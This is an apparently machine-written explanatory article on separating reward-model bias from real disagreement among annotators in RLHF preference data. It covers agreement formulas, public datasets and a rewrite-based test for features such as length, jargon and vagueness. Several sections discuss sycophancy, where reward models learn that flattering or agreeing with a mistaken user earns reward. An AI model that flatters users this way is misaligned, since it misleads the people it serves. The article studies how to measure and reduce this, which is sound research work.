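# Telling reward model bias apart from genuine disagreement among annotators

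## Why longer, flattering or hedged answers win: the possible explanations

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train or judge a language model. Reward models often give high scores to answers that are long, agree with the user or stay vague, and the reason is seldom obvious. The cause may be the reward model or the people whose choices it learned from, and sometimes the answer deserves its high score.

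*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes two answers to the question "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" from a public set of comparisons. One works through a numbered list of factors, starting with style, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The raters disagreed about which answer was better. If a reward model gives the long answer the higher score, a language model trained on such scores will produce more numbered lists, and someone will have to decide whether that is a defect.

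### From choices to scores

Usually, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The instructions can be brief. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for example, describes asking crowdworkers for the "more helpful and honest" response. Some projects also let raters mark a tie or say how much better the winner is. Others have raters grade each answer separately, and analysts infer the choice from the difference between the grades. When several people label the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority vote.

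The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, *r*. The standard link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and the chance that A wins rises toward 100% as its lead in score grows. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of them. This means that a score of 3 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 2 on another.

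The difference r_A − r_B is also called the log-odds of A winning, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a win rate *p*. A 70% win rate gives log-odds of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A 30% win rate gives −0.85, and an even chance gives 0. The scale is useful because effects add up on it. An effect of 0.85 raises a win rate from 50% to 70%, but from 90% to only about 95%.

A feature is any describable property of an answer, such as its length, its agreement with the user or its hedging. The lean toward a feature is how much that feature raises an answer's chance of winning, expressed as a win rate or in log-odds. The model excess is the reward model's lean minus the lean of the raters whose choices it was trained on, measured on the same pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't record who made each choice, so a rater who wants brevity and a rater who wants detail both affect the same score.

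### What could be going on

Several explanations fit the necklace case, and more than one can hold at a time.

The reward model may have a bias that its raters lack. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for this with pairs in which one answer is a deliberately worsened version of the other. In a pair about the benefits of exercise, one answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". If raters choose the specific answer and the reward model scores the vague one higher, the model's score does not reflect the raters' preference. Vagueness was one of the features on which models and people disagreed most. A model trained on people's choices can learn such a bias because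 features often occur together in ordinary answers. In 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of the two answers used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Raters may have been responding to something else in those answers, but a model trained on many such pairs can still learn to reward jargon, because jargon is easy to detect.

Raters may share the lean, in which case the model has copied them faithfully. A user asks, "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer tells the user they have a point and the other explains why many critics would disagree. If most raters choose the first, a reward model that does the same has a model excess of zero and will still teach a chatbot to flatter. This is more than a hypothetical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference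 data, in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) builds a theory on the same premise: raters reward agreement with a mistaken user, the reward model absorbs the idea that agreement is good, and training against that model strengthens it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the whole procedure of collecting choices, fitting a reward model and training on its scores. Sycophancy is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.)

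Raters may also differ in taste. For the same kind of question, one rater consistently chooses the short answer and another the list, and both would make the same choices a month later. Zhang and colleagues note that preference data often favor longer answers in aggregate, but they found that individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A single score per answer can only reflect one rater's preference or a compromise between them.

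Some preference labels are close to random. A rater who has to choose between two routine replies to "hello" will pick one, but might pick the other tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random replies on several issues. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. Purely random labels mainly dilute the preferences in the rest of the data. If attentive raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time and half of all labels are random, the data will show 60%. But an undecided rater may also fall back on whatever is easiest to see, such as length, which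 is visible before reading. In the two datasets they studied, the inconsistency did push in a particular direction, so unstable labels can create a skew as well as dilute one.

Raters may also be answering different questions. If a user writes that they have just failed their driving test, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will prefer the answer with the rules for rebooking, one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will prefer the sympathetic reply, and one who takes it to mean actionable will prefer a practice plan. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these three readings and argue that the resulting disagreement is not a difference in preference. The raters might all agree about which answer is the most informative. Asking each rater again will not reveal the problem, because each keeps to the same reading. Clearer instructions would help, but training a separate reward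 model for each rater would leave the different readings in place.

An answer with the feature may win because it is also better in other ways. Of two answers about resetting a router, the longer one may be the only one that mentions holding the button down for ten seconds. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *HelpSteer2* that longer answers tend to be more helpful, though not always. The correlation between length and rated helpfulness depends heavily on which answers are in the set. It was 0.20 in their first dataset and 0.08 in its successor, where stronger models wrote the answers. Natural pairs cannot easily show whether raters want the length or the information, but a controlled pair can, because its two answers are rewritten to differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. For example, a researcher could pad the 53-word necklace answer to 356 words without adding any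 facts, then check who still picks it.

Finally, a feature can suit some prompts and not others. A hedged answer is welcome when someone asks about combining two medicines but tiresome in small talk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar contrast between safety-critical and casual settings. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, raters show a mild preference for hedging that doesn't match their preference on either kind. A reward model that applied this mild preference everywhere would reward hedging too little on the medical question and too much in small talk, even though its average was right.

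### An average and a spread

A reward model can be biased however much or little annotators disagree, so one doesn't rule out the other. Bias is how far the model's average preference is from where it should be, while disagreement is how much individual raters vary around their own average.

Suppose half the raters choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs and the other half in 40%. Their average is 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds. On the same pairs, the reward model gives the longer answer an average 75% chance of being chosen, or 1.10 in log-odds. The model excess is therefore 15 percentage points, or 0.69 in log-odds, and the two groups of raters differ by 40 points. In this example, the model is biased and the raters also disagree. Lowering the model's average to 60% would remove the excess, but half the raters would still get longer answers than they like. The excess would be the same if all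 the raters chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs.

Disagreement among raters and bias in the reward model can occur together, so finding one does not rule out the other. Mistakes also add to the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation between people. How much of each to expect depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that when people count how often "Susan" occurs in a document, a dissenting answer is very likely a mistake, but when they judge whether a text is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, and no single label is correct. Choosing between two chatbot answers can resemble either task, depending on the prompt.

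### Biased compared with what?

"Where it should be" in the definition of bias needs a standard, and at least four are in use.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use raters' choices on controlled pairs as the standard. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs, and they hold that an ideal model would favor the altered answer about as often as people do. The model excess is based on this standard. It is the easiest standard to apply, but it cannot detect weaknesses that the raters share.

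A second option is to trust experts over the crowd. Researchers disagree about how much difference this makes, partly because they measure it at different levels. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports good agreement between the votes of website visitors and expert raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts with crowdworkers and argues that they differ a good deal on individual items, and that a ranking of only a few models hides this. The second result matters more for a reward model because it learns from individual items.

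*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses factual accuracy as its standard and treats favoring agreement over correctness as the failure. This standard is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it can't help with the necklace example, which is a matter of taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues point toward raters' considered judgment, meaning choices that stay the same over time and under different wording, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. This is probably closest to what most people mean by a preference, but it is also the hardest to measure, because one click per pair doesn't show whether a choice has any of these properties.

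Whether a reward model counts as biased can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose 70% of raters choose an answer that endorses a user's false claim, and the reward model predicts a 70% chance that a rater will choose it. The model is unbiased relative to its raters' choices but biased relative to factual accuracy. Anyone who reports a bias therefore has to state which standard they used as well as the size of the bias.

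### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets, which differ in whether several people judged the same item and whether labels from the same person can be linked.

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has four labels, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *RE-PO* (2025) counts 227 raters by their published identifiers, while Zhang and colleagues report 189.

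For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had US raters grade each answer from 1 to 5. It dropped about a tenth of the samples because raters disagreed too much, and excluded roughly half of all individual annotations in the process. It later released the individual ratings. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected direct comparisons from raters in 77 countries and regions. They kept the three labels per pair that agreed best and again discarded pairs with large disagreements. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* data card lists a score and a written reason for each label but has no field identifying the rater.

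For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the replies to their own prompts. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not confound the ratings, which makes PRISM poorly suited to studying length. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four answers, most of which were generated to express differing values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, call it the first preference dataset in which raters overlap on prompts, although MultiPref had four labels per pair the year before.

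HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, is older, and roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of its data. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Prompts almost never recur in LMArena's (2025) release of votes cast between April and July of that year, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page. An early release of 33,000 votes, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, includes anonymized user IDs, but the votes came from 13,000 internet addresses, an average of about two and a half votes each.

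| Dataset | Number of raters | Raters per item | Rater identity published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | 4 | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 3 to 5 | No |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | 3 to 5, at most 3 published | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1 | Yes, with a personal profile |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 1 | No |
| LMArena | Public visitors | In effect 1 | Yes, in the early release |

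## What the labels must contain before the causes can be separated

Suppose a project shows raters a long and a short answer to the necklace question, and 70% of the labels favor the long one. Two different populations could have produced that figure. In population A, every rater picks the longer answer 70% of the time and might choose differently if asked again. In population B, 70% of raters always pick the longer answer and 30% never do. A developer could please everyone in B by offering two styles, but A has no second group with a different preference.

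Two different raters agree 58% of the time in both A and B, so their agreement rate can't distinguish the two populations. In A, both raters pick the longer answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both pick the shorter with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In B, two randomly chosen raters both come from the majority 49% of the time and both from the minority 9% of the time. Telling the populations apart requires having the same person judge the same pair twice.

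| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled win rate of the longer answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between two different raters | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Agreement of a rater with their own earlier choice | 0.58 | 1.00 |

More raters per pair would not distinguish the two populations either. If ten people from a large pool judge the pair once each, the number who pick the longer answer follows the same distribution in A and B, and all ten pick it about 3% of the time. Extra raters make the estimate of the 70% more precise without showing what causes it. A small fixed panel is an exception. If the same ten people judge every pair, and in B seven of them prefer longer answers and three prefer shorter ones, the vote in B is always seven to three, while in A it varies. But an analyst who knows the panel is fixed already has some information about who the raters are.

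The same limit applies to real data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test on HelpSteer3 of whether strong judgments from some raters of a pair of answers predict which answer another rater will choose. Even if they do, we cannot tell from the votes whether the answers differ greatly in score or differ less but are judged with less noise.

### The agreement formula

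The toy case follows a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that a particular rater picks the longer answer in a particular pair. It varies from rater to rater, with mean *m* and variance *v*. A rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². The average of p² over raters is m² + v, so:

same-rater agreement = 1 − 2m + 2m² + 2v

For two different raters, the chances multiply and only the mean matters:

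different-rater agreement = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m + 2m²

Same-rater agreement minus different-rater agreement, on the same items, equals 2v, where v is the variance between raters. In population B the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the gap is 0.42. In a milder case, half the raters pick the longer answer 95% of the time and the other half 45%. The pooled win rate is still 70% and different raters still agree 58% of the time, but raters agree with themselves 70.5% of the time. Half of that 12.5-point gap gives a variance of 0.0625, so the standard deviation between raters is 0.25, which matches the 25-point distance of each group from the mean.

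Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the same result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, but they code the two choices as +1 and −1. This makes the variance four times as large, so in their version the gap is half the variance.

The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once the rater and the pair are fixed, which fails if raters remember their first answer. If raters in population A recognize a quarter of the repeated pairs and copy their first answer, same-rater agreement rises from 0.58 to 0.685. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 23 points between raters who are identical. A real change of mind between sessions lowers same-rater agreement instead, which hides differences between raters that existed in each session.

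The rate at which raters repeat their own labels and the rate at which they agree with each other must come from the same items. Two raters agree about 90% of the time when 95% of raters prefer one answer, but only half the time when raters split evenly. If an analyst takes the repeats from easy pairs and the comparisons between raters from hard ones, the first rate will be higher even if all the raters are alike.

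Averaging the gap between the two rates over many items is much safer than applying the rates to one item at a time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes a grid for classifying single items. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, that suggests differing perspectives. If they do both, that suggests an ambiguous item or careless work. The researchers tested the grid on 50 items from each of four language tasks, with 16 people who labeled everything twice. Two specialists then marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks bore no clear relation to the agreement rates. This is weak evidence against the grid, because the specialists often disagreed with each other too. However, with 16 repeats per item, a same-rater agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 21 points, so many items will land in the wrong cell.

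A large gap shows that raters differ in a stable way, but not why they differ or whether the minority's choices deserve respect. Saravanan and colleagues note that the cause could be lasting values or a different understanding of the task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) discusses content moderators who disagree about whether a post is "dehumanizing". Agreement rates are compatible with both the view that the written policy gives a single right answer, which some moderators miss, and the view that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of people find it so.

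### From one pair to a liking for long answers

In population B, the raters who always pick the longer necklace answer may want its point about matching the recipient's style, which the shorter answer lacks, and not care about length. An analyst can't say that a rater likes long answers without seeing the rater favor the longer answer in different pairs too.

In population C, 70% of raters always pick the longer answer on any given pair and 30% never do, but which raters make up the 30% changes from pair to pair. Raters who see the same pair again always make the same choice, as in B. But a rater's choice on the necklace pair doesn't predict their choice on a pair about resetting a router. Raters in C have stable preferences on individual pairs, but none of them has a general preference for longer answers.

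A version of the formula covers this case. For two different pairs, a match means that the longer answer is picked in both or the shorter answer in both. The match rate when one person judges both pairs, minus the match rate when two people judge one each, equals twice the covariance of *p* between the pairs. The covariance measures how far raters who lean toward length on one pair also do so on the other. In C the covariance is zero. In B it is 0.21, the full variance of *p*, if raters behave the same way on every pair.

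Comparing the two gaps shows how much of the difference between raters is general. If repeats of the same pair give an average gap of 12.5 points and different pairs give 5 points, about 40% of the stable difference carries over from pair to pair, and the rest depends on the particular answers. Remembering an earlier answer also affects the gap for different pairs much less, since the second pair is new.

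Ghafouri and colleagues call this cross-item consistency and say it requires data on who gave each label and several items that bear on the same value. Even with these data, a preference for one feature can be mistaken for a preference for another if the two features occur together. If the longer answer is usually the one with headings and bullet points, a rater who likes formatting will look like a rater who likes length.

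### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

With anonymous labels, even a sophisticated model cannot recover the differences between raters if it is trained in the usual way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance across people of the difference in score between two answers, meaning that no such estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value as the data grow. An M-estimator assigns a loss to each observation and picks the parameter values that minimize the total. Least squares, maximum likelihood and the usual training of reward models all work this way.

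Each anonymous label adds one of two losses to the total, depending on which answer won. Over a large dataset, the share of each loss depends only on the pooled win rate for that pair of answers. Two populations with the same pooled win rates therefore lead to the same estimate. If their variances differ, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them, however much data is collected.

The milder example above shows what goes missing. If every rater picks the longer answer 70% of the time, the difference in score is 0.85 for everyone and its variance is zero. If half the raters pick it 95% of the time and half 45%, the differences are 2.94 and −0.20, with a mean of 1.37 and a variance of 2.47. The pooled win rate is 70% in both cases, so even the average score difference is out of reach. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result: without information about the raters, no method can learn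 to rank answers by their average score across people. (Ordinary training ranks them by Borda count, an answer's average win rate against the alternatives in the data.)

These results apply when nothing more is known about the raters. Assuming a small number of rater types may make it possible to identify a mixture, but then the conclusion depends partly on that assumption.

Pairs of labels from the same person can help separate the causes. The analyst needs to know that one person gave both labels, but doesn't need a name or a profile. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to train what they call a joint likelihood model, *J*. It takes two comparisons and predicts the chance that one person picks the second answer in both. The training label is 1 if the person did so and 0 otherwise.

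To find the variance for a single comparison, the analyst gives *J* that comparison twice. If *p* is a rater's chance of picking the second answer, the output, J₁, estimates the average of p². The analyst then reverses the two answers in the second copy, and the output, J₂, estimates the average of p(1 − p). The sum of the two is the average of *p*, which gives:

variance of *p* = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

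With the longer answer in second place, population A has J₁ = 0.49 and J₂ = 0.21, so the variance is 0.49 − 0.70² = 0. Population B has J₁ = 0.70 and J₂ = 0, so the variance is 0.70 − 0.70² = 0.21. This calculation is the agreement formula in another form.

To convert the variance of *p* into a variance of score differences, Shirali and colleagues divide it by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average score difference. In the example with 95% and 45%, this gives 2.40, close to the true 2.47. But that calculation uses the true average of 1.37, which an auditor cannot calculate from anonymous data. Using the pooled log-odds of 0.85 instead gives 1.42. The conversion also fails for raters who always or never pick the longer answer, because their score differences are infinite. The variance of *p* is therefore safer to report in an audit.

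The two comparisons in each of *J*'s training pairs can also involve different items, so *J* can be trained on data in which nobody judged the same pair twice. Its estimate for a repeated comparison is then extrapolated from different comparisons, and checking it requires some real repeats.

Shirali and colleagues tested the paired method only in a small simulation with three types of rater and 40 possible answers. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, favored compromise answers in the middle of the range. The answers with the highest average score were toward the two ends, and correcting for the estimated variance moved the result toward them. Their experiment with a real language model used much richer data. They simulated raters who liked long, short or mid-length text, and for each pair they sampled choices from all three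 types until the three agreed. A reward model trained on those labels matched the average score in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels.

### Raters who have no preference

Repeats leave one ambiguity. Saravanan and colleagues describe three populations that all split 50–50 on a pair when raters have to choose:

| Population | Pooled win rate | Same-rater agreement | Share who would choose "tie" |
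|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeats distinguish the second population from the others, and a tie option distinguishes the third, so telling all three apart requires both. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, in general, repeats identify the stable differences between raters and a tie option identifies how often raters have no preference.

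Using repeated comparisons to detect raters who have no preference assumes that they choose as if tossing a fair coin. If they instead pick the longer answer both times, their labels will look stable and they will appear to prefer long answers. Offering a tie option can reveal that they have no preference, which repeating the comparison cannot do.

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many labels would guarantee a correct diagnosis of one pair with 95% probability. If the true values lie at least 0.2 from the cutoffs on their scale, this takes about 15,300 ordinary labels, 3,800 repeats and 240 labels with a tie option in the worst case. In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to tell the cases apart reliably. Even that is far more than any preference project collects for one pair, so a realistic audit has to average over many pairs.

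### What to collect

The figures below are for a hypothetical project with 3,000 ordinary labels, three on each of 1,000 pairs. The sizes of the additions are rough planning estimates.

| What to collect | What it detects | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identities | Leans that follow a person from pair to pair | No extra labels, some work on privacy |
| Repeated items | Unstable labels | 400 labels |
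| Overlapping items | Disagreement about the same pair | 1,000 pairs covered instead of 3,000 |
| Swapped answer order | A habit of picking the first or second answer | No extra labels |
| Controlled pairs | A response to the feature itself | 600 labels for two features, plus the rewriting |
| Tie option | Raters with no preference | Fewer labels that name a winner |
| Written reasons | Mistakes and different readings of the task | More time per label |
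| Two rater pools | Leans peculiar to the people hired | 900 labels on 300 pairs, more expensive if from experts |
| Prompt authors kept apart from raters | Differences in what people ask about | No extra labels, but raters know less about what the author wanted |

The extra labels come to 1,900, which adds 63% to the original 3,000. A team that can't collect that many should start with the rater identities, the swapped order and the tie option, which need no extra labels, and then add the repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues respond similarly to the objection about cost, arguing that even a small subset of repeated items is informative, but they don't say how small it can be.

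Each label must record who gave it. A random code for each rater is enough, but the code has to stay the same across sessions so that a rater's repeat labels can be matched to their earlier ones.

With 400 repeated items, same-rater agreement has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a smaller check in which 10 participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. Its margin is about 11 points, which is small enough to tell population A from population B but too large to detect a modest difference between raters. Both margins are calculated as if the repeats were independent, so they are somewhat too small when a few people supply all the repeats.

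The right interval between a rater's first and repeat labels is uncertain. *Consistency is Key* reviews 56 publications that reported same-rater agreement. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session, when memory is strongest. Two earlier studies that compared intervals found that consistency fell as the interval grew, which could reflect either fading memory or changes of mind. *Consistency is Key* used a two-week interval, and 16 of its 30 raters completed both rounds. At that rate, a project that wants 400 repeat labels would have to request about 750.

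**Overlapping items.** Three raters per pair are better than two. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts on each MultiPref pair gave different labels half the time. On those pairs, the tie-breaking rule alone determines the expert "majority". An odd number of raters reduces the problem, but three raters can still give three different labels if "tie" is an option.

The software should randomize which answer comes first and record the order. When annotators are shown a pair again, half of these repeats should keep the original order and half should reverse it. Someone who always clicks the first answer will pick the same answer again whenever the order is kept and the other answer whenever it is reversed. If every repeat is reversed, this habit looks the same as an unstable preference. Human raters may not need much correction, because *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no sign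 that its participants favored either position. Language models used in place of human raters do need it. *Whose Gold?* found that reversing the order changed the choices of three such models on 24% to 45% of pairs.

A few pairs of identical answers help check whether raters are paying attention. In a preference project, an attentive rater should call these pairs ties. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study of how similar two answers are that included this check, along with pairs repeated after a long delay and in reversed order.

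Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 controlled pairs and three raters for each feature, which gave 600 labels for two features. The same raters should judge both the controlled and the natural pairs. Otherwise, a difference between the two sets could come from the raters.

The labels must include a tie option, which raters use very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared items for aesthetic quality, and one rater never declared a tie while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. According to the paper, this suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. A rater who never declares a tie may just dislike the option. The instructions should therefore explain when to use it, and analysts should compare each rater's ties with that person's usual rate.

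**Written reasons.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding raters who read "helpful" differently by interviewing them about the criteria, or by testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. Asking raters for a reason takes less work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes a short list of reasons: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Raters who gave the same reason seemed somewhat more likely to agree on the answer, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The list also cannot show what a rater means by "more helpful", so a sample of labels should include a sentence explaining the reason in the rater's own words.

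Reasons can also help separate mistakes from differences in judgment. *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, proposes a two-round procedure for doing this when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A preference project could adapt it by collecting a choice and a reason first, then asking raters later whether the reason justifies the choice. The reason "The short answer leaves out gold" is a mistake if the short answer mentions gold, while "I only wanted a quick suggestion" is a preference.

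*Whose Gold?* found that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where each pool was unanimous. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's builders and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items. Unanimous pairs are probably easier, so the true rates may be higher. A reward model trained on one pool can therefore look biased to the other even if it matches its own raters perfectly.

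If people judge answers to their own questions, differences in taste get mixed up with differences in subject. A programmer who asks for code and a cook who asks for ingredient substitutions may seem to disagree about length when each only wants what the question requires. Assigning prompts to raters at random separates the two, but nobody knows better than the person who wrote the prompt whether an answer was useful. A project can keep a subset in which that person and two others judge the same answers, and check whether the prompt writer's choices differ.

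### Where the public datasets fall short

The agreement formula needs two numbers, and the best-known public datasets usually lack at least one of them.

*Whose Gold?* notes that PRISM has only one rater per conversation, so agreement between different raters is undefined. PRISM does contain some repeat ratings by the same person, because participants sometimes entered the same or nearly the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by a single participant. These pairs are a convenience sample, and some are trivial, such as greetings. Participants' tastes are also hard to separate from their choice of subjects.

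The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only the average of several raters' scores, which hides any disagreement among them. The individual ratings were released later, so agreement between different raters can now be measured, and Xu and colleagues call on other projects to release theirs too. But the ratings carry no rater identifiers, so nobody can link two labels from the same person to measure same-rater agreement. HelpSteer3 also lacks these identifiers.

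MultiPref and Community Alignment come closest to what is needed, with several raters on at least some items and an identifier for each rater. An analyst can use them to measure how consistently each rater prefers longer responses across different pairs. However, neither dataset was designed around having the same rater judge a pair more than once. If a rater's choices on different pairs seem inconsistent, an analyst cannot tell whether that person's preferences depend on the content or whether they would have answered differently on another day.

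## Testing whether the reward model favors a feature more than people do

Repeated items and rater identities tell an analyst about the people. To find out whether the reward model adds a lean of its own, people and the reward model have to judge the same controlled pairs. The test has five steps:

1. Choose one feature and write down what counts as having it.
2. Take ordinary answers and have a language model rewrite each one to add the feature (or remove it, if the answer already has it). Then have it rewrite the result to reverse the change.
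3. Show people the two rewritten versions in random order and record every vote.
4. Have the reward model score both versions.
5. Compare how far people and the reward model lean toward the version with the feature.

### Why rewrite twice

Comparing the scores of existing answers with and without the feature would be easier than rewriting the same answer, but if the long answers in a dataset are also the accurate ones, the effect of accuracy will look like an effect of length. Rewriting avoids this problem but has a smaller one, because a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others too.

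In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by testing whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model gave −7.6 to one that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When GPT-4o rewrote this review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again. The spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect.

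RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, always compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Let y′ be the first rewrite and y″ the rewrite of that rewrite. The effect of the feature on the score *r* is:

- r(y″) − r(y′), if the original answer had the feature
- r(y′) − r(y″), if it did not

The average over many answers estimates the feature's effect. When Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words, the estimates from a single rewrite and from simply comparing existing reviews fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate, which uses two rewrites, stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

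The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. Spelling corrections fit this description well, but the side effects fit it poorly when the feature is length, because a language model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so the changes don't cancel out. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs with RATE, illustrate their length feature with a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would count as useful advice.

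The rewriting instruction also determines which feature the test measures. For vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to cover more aspects without much detail, and then to pick the most relevant aspect and go deeper at roughly the same length. Their test therefore compares breadth with depth, and someone who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the "vague" answer. For structure, their appendix prints an instruction to remove agreeable language instead of the expected instruction to remove lists. This is probably a copying error, but it is a reason to read a sample of the finished pairs before paying raters to judge them.

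Rewriting twice can change conclusions about real reward models. Reber and colleagues tested several leading ones and found that the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of the simple comparison.

### What the test found for five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie.

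The researchers then ran seven models on the same pairs. Four were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models that read both answers and pick the better one.

They report two measures. Let Δs be the model's score for the altered answer, which has more of the feature, minus its score for the base answer. Over N pairs:

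Skew = (number of pairs with Δs > 0) / N

Miscalibration = (number of pairs where the model's choice differs from the human majority's) / N

Miscalibration here means a rate of conflict. Statisticians normally use "calibration" to describe whether events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

The reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The rates differed widely from one feature to another:

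| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human majority's skew | Miscalibration | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 45% | 16% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 13% to 15% | 42% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human figure | About 50% | 41% | 22% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 57% |

(The last column is calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, and the limit for length follows from the average and the other four features.)

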